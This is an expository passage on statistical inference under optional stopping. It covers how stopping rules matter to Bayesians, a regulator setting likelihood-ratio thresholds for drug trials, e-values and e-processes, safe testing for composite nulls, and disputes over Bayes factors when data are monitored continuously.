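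Bayesians also need the stopping rule for some tasks after the data are in. Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, argues that once an outcome has been observed, other possible outcomes matter only for classical inference, but that the full range of outcomes is still relevant to both approaches. For example, a Bayesian choosing between the two nine-patient designs must consider every way each could end. Gelman (2014) adds that the stopping rule enters Bayesian analysis through model checking as well as inference. A Bayesian may check a model by simulating new data from it and comparing them with the real data, and the stopping rule is needed to determine when each simulated experiment ends.

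### A regulator who can be gamed

Gandenberger accepts that a noninformative stopping rule leaves a Bayesian's beliefs unchanged, but argues that it can still change what a Bayesian should do. For example, a regulator might announce in advance the likelihood ratio a new drug must reach. A company scientist who wants approval whether or not the drug works would then choose the design with the best chance of reaching that ratio.

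Suppose half of all such drugs work, and approving a useless one is eight times as bad as missing a good one. The regulator should then approve when the ratio is above 8 and is indifferent at exactly 8. Count the benefit of approving a good drug as 1. If companies run the nine-patient trial, the average value of the policy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.874) - \tfrac{1}{2}(8)(0.0376) \approx 0.29$$

per drug. If they monitor every patient and have enough money to continue for a thousand, they will get almost every good drug approved and one useless drug in eight:

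$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(8)(0.125) = 0.$$

The regulator gains nothing, because every approval now comes at a ratio of exactly 8, where the expected benefit and harm cancel. A planned trial often ends well above 8, and the regulator's benefit comes from those results.

Gandenberger derives a general condition. Let k be the ratio at which the regulator is indifferent. Let Δ₀ be the amount by which monitoring raises the probability of approval for a useless drug, and Δₐ the corresponding amount for a good one. The regulator should demand a higher ratio from monitored trials than from planned ones if and only if

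$$k\,\Delta_0 > \Delta_a.$$

In this example, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.13. The condition may fail when the ratio tends to far overshoot its target, because some monitored trials then also end well above k.

According to Gandenberger, a regulator who meets this condition may refuse monitored trials altogether, as frequentist practice often does. A ban goes too far in this example, because a higher threshold for monitored trials discourages the abuse and keeps much of the benefit of monitoring. If the regulator demands a ratio of 64 from monitored trials and leaves the threshold for planned ones at 8, a company that thinks its drug is as likely as not to work will still prefer to monitor, since its chance of approval is 0.51 with monitoring and 0.46 without. If extra patients cost nothing, the value to the regulator is then 0.44 per drug, compared with 0.29 under a ban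 that leaves only nine-patient trials.

Either policy works only if the regulator sticks to it. When a monitored trial ends at 32, the regulator's beliefs and costs favour approval, and companies that expect the regulator to give in will ignore the higher threshold. Gandenberger avoids this difficulty by assuming that the announcement binds the regulator. Real regulators and journal editors deal with the same people repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep their word.

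Gandenberger describes the last survivor of an apocalypse, who has a disease and finds a supply of a drug for it, along with a report of the drug's trial. Nobody is left to learn from the survivor's choice. Gandenberger holds that the survivor should ignore the stopping rule, but admits that some people will feel otherwise. If the report gives every result and the survivor has firm prior odds, it is hard to see what the stopping rule could add. The case is less clear if the survivor has no idea how often new drugs work, because the trial's error rate may be the only other information available.

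### What all Bayesians must agree on

A likelihoodist may hope to keep what Bayesians say about evidence without adopting a particular prior. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, work out how much of this can be kept if a conclusion counts only when Bayesians agree on it whatever their priors. They separate the likelihood principle from the two parts of Hacking's law, which they call the weak law (which of two hypotheses a result favours) and the strong law (by how much).

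With numerical probabilities, all three match points on which all Bayesians agree. Two results have proportional likelihoods exactly when they lead to the same posterior probabilities from every prior. As long as neither hypothesis was ruled out at the start, a result with a likelihood ratio of 12 raises the odds of the favoured hypothesis over its rival more than a result with a ratio of 10.8 does, whatever the prior odds.

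Mayo-Wilson and Saraf then do without numerical probabilities, because scientists often judge evidence without statistics, as Lavoisier did when he rejected the phlogiston theory of combustion. They assume only that people can make comparisons such as "this result is more likely under one hypothesis than that result is under another", and that these comparisons obey a few rules of consistency. The rules are too weak to guarantee that the comparisons can be represented by probabilities. A version of the weak law still holds, as does a somewhat restricted version of the likelihood principle, but the strong law does not, because there is no ratio to calculate without numbers.

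Mayo-Wilson and Saraf's results cover stopping rules. In their example, the survival rate with a conventional cancer treatment is 94%. Of 100 patients given a new treatment, two die, and the second to die is the hundredth patient. The p-value is 0.057 if the investigators planned to treat 100 patients and 0.016 if they planned to stop at the second death. This sequence of deaths and survivals has the same probability under both plans, whatever the true survival rate. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that if a fair coin had decided between the plans, anyone whose comparisons obey their rules would have to draw the same conclusions about survival whichever plan the coin selected. The proof assumes a finite number of hypotheses and a person who can compare any two possibilities, and they expect it to extend to some infinite cases.

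A frequentist can accept the theorem but deny that evidence is whatever changes the beliefs of every consistent person in the same way. Still, the theorem shows that the stopping rule principle needs assumptions much weaker than Bayesian probability. It supports Royall less, because his benchmarks of 8 and 32 need the strong law, the part that Hacking had given up in 1972.

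## E-values and tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring, since 2019

Royall used the 1/k limit only for planning studies. Since about 2019, a group of statisticians has built a theory of testing on it. In this theory, an investigator may look at the data at any time and stop for any reason, and the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis stays below a chosen level. The basic tool is the e-value, which in the simplest case is an ordinary likelihood ratio. Statisticians have also constructed e-values for composite hypotheses, to which the law of likelihood does not apply.

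### From likelihood ratios to e-values

An e-value is the observed value of a non-negative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Take the null hypothesis that a coin is fair and the alternative that it lands heads with probability 0.65. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio for the alternative by 0.65/0.5 = 1.3, and each tail multiplies it by 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If the coin is fair, the average factor is

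$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) = 1,$$

so the ratio has an expected value of 1 after any number of tosses and is an e-value. The same holds for any alternative fixed in advance and any simple null, for the reason that made the likelihood ratio a martingale. By Markov's inequality, an investigator who looks once and rejects the null when E is at least 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

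Repeated looks at the data require an e-process. This is a sequence of statistics whose expected value under the null is at most 1 no matter when the investigator stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data so far. The likelihood ratio for a fixed alternative is an e-process, but Chugg and colleagues warn that a sequence of separate e-values may not be one. Suppose a statistic equals 32 if the last five tosses were all heads and 0 otherwise. For a fair coin, its expected value is 1 at each toss from the fifth on, yet someone who waits for five heads in a row before stopping is certain to finish with 32.

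With an e-process, the investigator can reject the null as soon as the value reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens under a true null is at most α. This bound holds even if the investigator stops early because the money ran out or continues because the results looked promising, so the investigator does not have to plan the number of looks in advance.

The price is a stricter threshold. For normal data and a single look, the probability of a misleading likelihood ratio of 20 is at most 0.007, far below the permitted 5%. Converting between e-values and p-values is also costly. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, but the reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value, because its expected value under the null is infinite. One valid conversion is

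$$E = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

which turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only 2.2. It takes a p-value of about 0.0006 to get 20. Chugg and colleagues advise designing an e-value for the problem instead.

### Evidence as money won

In 2021 the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed reporting evidence against a hypothesis as the money made by betting against it. Like Ville's gambler, someone who bets against the hypothesis that the coin is fair can keep their capital equal to the likelihood ratio. If the alternative is a 0.65 probability of heads, the gambler starts with one dollar and stakes 30% of their capital on heads at even odds before each toss. After 112 heads in 185 tosses, they have about 28 dollars.

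A bettor in Shafer's game gets no help from leaving the table when ahead, the trick that Good saw in significance tests, because the expected capital on leaving is at most one dollar if the coin is fair. The 28 dollars is also as much evidence against a fair coin after 185 tosses as it would be after 10,000. Likelihoodists want this property, which p-values lack.

A low e-value does not generally support the null, because a gambler who never bets finishes with the starting dollar however biased the coin is. According to Chugg and colleagues, a low e-value can support the null only if its reciprocal is an e-value when the two hypotheses are swapped, and if the alternative is a serious claim about the world. The likelihood ratio between two fixed biases of a coin meets both conditions, so Royall's practice of treating the ratio as evidence for either hypothesis still works in that case.

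A large e-value need not support any particular alternative. In 2005 Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev tested random number generators by trying to shorten their output with ordinary data compression programs. Suppose such a program encodes a reported sequence of 1,000 coin tosses in 980 bits. At most about one sequence in a million can be shortened that much, and the corresponding e-value is 2²⁰, or about a million. This is very strong evidence against a fair coin, but nobody would conclude that the compression program describes how the sequence arose. In 1959 Barnard had wanted a test like this, which could judge a single hypothesis without a serious rival. He thought its result would have to depend on the stopping rule, but the value of an e-process does not. The investigator must choose the program before seeing the data, because anyone could write one afterwards that shortens a particular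 sequence.

E-values from successive studies can also be multiplied. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1, after which the boss offers to pay for 30 more. Computing an ordinary p-value from all 80 patients would be wrong, because the second group would not exist without the first result. They argue that the original p-value is invalid even if the offer is withdrawn, provided that some other result would have led to more patients. Mayo rejects that view of p-values. The disagreement doesn't arise for e-values. If the first group gives an e-value of 5 and the second gives 6, the combined value is 30. The second e-value has a mean of at most 1 under the null whatever the first one was, so the decision to continue can depend on the first result. The first e-value also remains valid if the second group is never recruited.

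### When the alternative is unknown

If the true probability of heads is 0.55, a gambler who keeps betting on 0.65 is certain to lose nearly everything in the long run. Someone who suspects a bias but does not know its size needs a more flexible bet, and there are two standard ways to construct one.

The first is to average the likelihood over possible alternatives, using weights fixed beforehand, as Robbins did. If every probability of heads between 0 and 1 gets equal weight, h heads in n tosses give the ratio

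$$E = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}}.$$

The second method is to estimate the probability of heads from past tosses and bet on the next one accordingly. After h heads in n tosses, the gambler might use the estimate

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

This estimate starts at 1/2, so the gambler stakes nothing on the first toss. After one head it is 2/3, and a second head then multiplies the capital by 4/3. The product of these factors is exactly the formula for the uniform average, so the two methods are the same for this estimate. Other estimates are also valid, because each is fixed before the toss on which the gambler bets, but a valid estimate can still lead to a reckless bet. If the first toss were a head, a gambler who used the plain proportion of heads so far would stake everything on heads from then on and lose all the capital at the first tail.

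Choosing the alternative that best fits all the tosses amounts to betting after seeing the result. The ratio is then 2 after one toss, whichever way the coin lands. If the coin is fair, the expected ratio is 2.5 after two tosses, 2.9 after three and about 29 after 500. The next table compares the three methods when a sequence begins with a run of heads.

| Heads in a row | Bet on 0.65 | Uniform average | Best-fitting alternative |
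|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 32 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 28 | 256 |
| 12 | 23 | 315 | 4,096 |

In 2026, Polson and colleagues simulated tossing a fair coin up to 500 times, checking the likelihood ratio after every toss and rejecting fairness if it reached 20. With a fixed alternative of 0.65, they falsely rejected fairness in 4.2% of 10,000 runs, slightly below the 5% limit. With the best-fitting alternative, they did so in 22.5%. More than a quarter of those false rejections came from runs that began with five identical tosses, which happens one time in 16 and already gives a ratio of 32. Blume and Choi's formula for alternatives chosen from the data also gives 22.5% if monitoring begins at the fifth toss, although the close agreement is partly luck, since they derived the formula for normal data.

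Dividing the best-fitting ratio by its expected value corrects it for a study of fixed length. Polson and colleagues show that this correction fails under continuous monitoring because the implied bets depend on when the study will end. After a first tail, the corrected method gives a second tail a probability of 0.800 in a study of two tosses and 0.785 in a study of seven, so a gambler who doesn't know how long the study will last cannot place the second bet.

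The uniform average avoids this problem but takes longer to detect a bias than a bet on the correct probability. If 65% of tosses are heads, the bet on 0.65 reaches 20 after about 66 tosses and the uniform average after about 114. If only 55% are heads, the bet on 0.65 keeps losing, while the uniform average reaches 20 after about 1,270 tosses.

Kager and Meester (2026), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, give a useful approximation to the uniform average. If the number of heads is u standard deviations from half the tosses, the ratio is roughly

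$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}\;e^{u^2/2}.$$

For the likelihood ratio to reach 20, the number of heads must be about 3.2 standard deviations from an even split after 100 tosses, 3.8 after 10,000 and 4.4 after a million. This required distance grows faster than the fluctuations described by the law of the iterated logarithm, so continuing to toss a fair coin no longer guarantees a ratio of 20. The drawback is that some results with small p-values provide no evidence against a fair coin. Kager and Meester calculate that 4,852 heads in 10,000 tosses have a p-value of 0.003 but a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

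Royall's law covers only part of this reasoning. If a machine picks a coin's bias at random, with every value equally probable, and then tosses the coin, every sequence of tosses has a definite probability, so the law applies to a comparison between the machine and a fair coin. But a likelihoodist wants to know whether this particular coin is biased, and the ratio measures the evidence for that only if the weights describe how probable the different biases are, which makes them a prior. The ratio also depends on which weights are chosen. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, uniform weights give a ratio of 0.91, slightly in favour of a fair coin, while equal weights on only the values from 0.5 to 0.7 give about 4.4 in favour of a bias.

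An investigator who only wants to control the error rate does not have to justify the weights. The chance of a false discovery is at most 5% with either choice, as long as the investigator makes it before the first toss. Bad weights do delay the discovery of a real bias.

### Composite null hypotheses

Suppose a trial compares two treatments, and the null hypothesis is that their recovery rates are equal. This null is composite because it leaves the common rate unspecified. An e-value for it must have an expected value of at most 1 at every common rate. Averaging over the rates with a prior, as a Bayesian would, guarantees only that the expected value is 1 on average over the prior, so it may exceed 1 at the true rate.

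To address this problem, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen's *Safe Testing* (2019) looked for the e-value whose logarithm has the largest expected value when the alternative is true. The logarithm is the natural choice because winnings multiply from one bet to the next. A gambler who maximised expected winnings instead would stake everything on heads whenever heads seemed more likely, and would soon be ruined. The paper's central theorem, as *E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families* (2023) states it, is that under very weak conditions the best e-value is a likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the alternative, and its denominator is the member of the null, or average of several members, that is closest to the alternative in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

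A small example shows why the nearest distribution matters. Suppose patients enter the trial in pairs, one for each treatment, and the alternative is that 60% recover on the new treatment and 40% on the old. The nearest null distribution has a rate of 50% for both. On the new treatment, a recovery then multiplies the e-value by 1.2 and a failure by 0.8, and on the old treatment these factors are reversed. If both treatments really have the same recovery rate θ, the expected factor for a pair is

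$$(0.8 + 0.4\theta)(1.2 - 0.4\theta) = 0.96 + 0.16\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

Since θ(1 − θ) is never more than 1/4, the expected factor is at most 1 for every θ. If the investigator had instead compared the alternative with a common rate of 30%, the expected factor would be 1.41 at a true rate of 50%, and the gambler would make money on average even though the null was true. With the correct comparison, the e-value reaches 20 after about 75 pairs if the alternative is true.

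When the alternative is composite too, *Safe Testing* recommends the e-value with the highest worst-case growth. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) points out that this can be much too pessimistic. If the alternatives include values arbitrarily close to the null, worst-case growth is close to zero for any bet, and the criterion may select a bet that can never reject the null. A later version of the criterion compares the growth under each alternative with the best growth possible under that alternative.

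In 2020, Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced another general method, which combines bets estimated from past data with the best-fitting member of the null. Unlike the alternative, the null member can safely be chosen using all the data, because choosing the best-fitting one can only reduce the e-value. Chugg and colleagues note that the method is valid at every stopping time but sometimes wastes evidence.

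For normal data with an unknown standard deviation σ, a neater solution is a Bayes factor for a mean of zero that uses a prior on σ proportional to 1/σ. This Bayes factor is an e-process whatever the value of σ, even though the prior integrates to infinity. It therefore doesn't require σ to be known, as Royall's plan for 55 observations did, but it still needs a prior for the effect size.

These guarantees reduce power somewhat in small studies. *Safe Testing* compared its e-values with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for a difference between two proportions, in examples with ten subjects per group. Fisher's test had at least 80% power over a wider range of true differences because it does not have to stay valid when an investigator tests the data repeatedly as they accumulate.

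### Bayes factors under optional stopping

A Bayes factor is a ratio of likelihoods, each averaged over a prior. If the null is simple, the Bayes factor against it is an e-value, and when the null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however long the experimenter continues. Psychologists have nevertheless disagreed about whether Bayes factors are reliable under optional stopping. The question matters in practice because many researchers look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. Sanborn and Hills's *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (2014) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% admitted to stopping early because they had found what they wanted.

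Jeffrey Rouder used a simulation in 2014 to argue that optional stopping was no problem for Bayesians. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes it. The null was a mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. Under the alternative, Rouder drew a new mean for each experiment from a standard normal distribution. Both hypotheses started with equal odds. In 40,000 experiments, sampling stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for one hypothesis, about 3.5 times as many had been generated under that hypothesis as under the other. The same was true at other odds, with or without optional stopping.

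This result was inevitable because a sequence of data with a Bayes factor of 10 is ten times as probable when the mean is drawn from the prior as when it is zero, regardless of why the experimenter stopped there. The simulation illustrates a theorem about experiments whose true effects follow the prior.

Sanborn and Hills instead fixed the coin's true probability of heads. They compared the hypothesis of a fair coin with a uniform average over all biases, tossed the coin up to 100,000 times, and stopped when the Bayes factor reached 10 to 1 for the hypothesis the experimenter wanted to support. When the coin was fair, an experimenter who wanted to show bias succeeded less than one time in ten, as the limit requires. When the true probability of heads was 0.55, an experimenter who wanted to show that the coin was fair succeeded more than one time in ten. Within the first 200 tosses, this experimenter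 was even more likely to succeed than one who wanted to show the bias.

A biased coin can look fair even without optional stopping. With a single look after 200 tosses, anything from 97 to 103 heads favours a fair coin by at least 10 to 1, and a coin with a 0.55 probability of heads gives such a result 15% of the time. The uniform average spreads its weight over large biases that the data soon contradict, so at first a slightly biased coin looks fair by comparison. Optional stopping makes this error more common. Sanborn and Hills found the same pattern in a Bayesian version of the t-test with 20 to 200 observations. The rate of misleading evidence against a true null stayed within the limit, but when the true effect was a small 0.2 standard deviations, strong evidence for no effect appeared more often than the limit.

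They also tested two fixed hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.25 or 0.75, when the true probability lay between them. At a true probability of 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75, an experimenter could still obtain 10-to-1 evidence for 0.25 more than half the time. This only requires tails to get three ahead of heads, which eventually happens with probability (0.45/0.55)³, or about 0.55.

De Heide and Grünwald repeated Rouder's check with a popular default prior for the t-test, a Cauchy distribution. When they drew the true effects from this prior, the reported odds were accurate. They then used a single effect whenever the alternative was true, that of an imagined fertiliser that raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With ten observations, the reported odds were somewhat inaccurate. When sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or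 after 25 observations, the reported odds in experiments that stopped early were well above the true odds. In a similar comparison of two proportions, the reported odds no longer even roughly matched the true odds under optional stopping.

In the coin example, an experimenter who uses the uniform average and stops at 10 to 1 will stop after seven tosses if they all land the same way, with a ratio of 16. If the biased coins have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a biased coin is in fact 16 times as likely as a fair one to produce such a run. If every biased coin has a probability of 0.55 for one side or the other, a biased coin is only 1.2 times as likely to produce it. Early stopping selects results that would be typical of extreme biases, so it matters a great deal whether such biases exist.

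De Heide and Grünwald accept that Rouder's conclusion is right for people whose priors match their beliefs, but they object that this describes few users of default priors. The Cauchy prior implies more than a one-in-twenty chance that a new fertiliser will raise the average height of corn from 2 metres to 8 or more. Some default priors also change with the design, so a researcher who planned 40 pots and stops at 23 would not know which prior to use.

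The three papers agree more than their titles suggest. A Bayes factor keeps its meaning under optional stopping for someone who believes the prior. If the null is simple, it also limits the probability of false rejection, whether or not one believes the prior. Neither property prevents the Bayes factor from strongly favoring a null that is only slightly wrong, which can mislead someone who doesn't believe the prior.

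### Is error control part of the evidence?

Developers of e-values often describe them as measures of evidence, but they disagree about whether the error guarantee is what makes them so. Chugg and colleagues list 21 properties that various schools want from a measure of evidence, including long-run error control, which they attribute to the frequentist tradition. They do not intend the list as a scorecard or try to settle the dispute between the schools. In their view, an e-value can be interpreted as money won without mentioning an error rate, and the guarantee is a further benefit.

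They are less neutral about the best-fitting ratio. It can still be calculated under optional stopping, and its value does not depend on the stopping rule. But they see no clear justification for using it there, because it has neither valid error rates nor a trustworthy prior to support it. What they accept as evidence therefore depends partly on error control.

Polson and colleagues separate evidence, error control and the choice of threshold more sharply. They measure evidence with the likelihood ratio, use Ville's inequality to bound the error rate for whatever threshold the investigator chooses, and determine the best threshold from the prior odds and the relative seriousness of the two errors. With even prior odds and a false rejection eight times as bad as a missed effect, the best threshold is 8. This is close to Royall's division between evidence, planning and action, except that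 their error guarantee remains valid as the data come in.

Both papers leave e-values between Royall's view of evidence and Mayo's. Suppose two people see 60 heads in 100 tosses. One started with 1 dollar, bet on a probability of 0.6 from the first toss, and now has about 7.5 dollars. The other noticed afterwards that 0.6 fits best. Royall would say that both have the same evidence for 0.6 over 0.5, while Mayo would give the first person more credit. Only the first person has an e-value, so the theory matches Mayo's view on hypotheses chosen from the data. But it matches Royall's view on stopping rules, because the first person would have the same 7.5 dollars whether they had planned 100 tosses or stopped on a whim.

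Royall would still object that the e-value depends on the gambler's choice of weights. The same 60 heads give an e-value of 0.91 with uniform weights and 4.4 with weights between 0.5 and 0.7, and both are valid against the same null. Chugg and colleagues concede that e-values only partly satisfy the requirement that evidence not depend on the analyst, and that e-values in general violate the strict likelihood principle. When there is a definite alternative, Chugg and colleagues would choose the e-value that grows fastest under it. For two simple hypotheses, that e-value is the likelihood ratio Royall would have reported.
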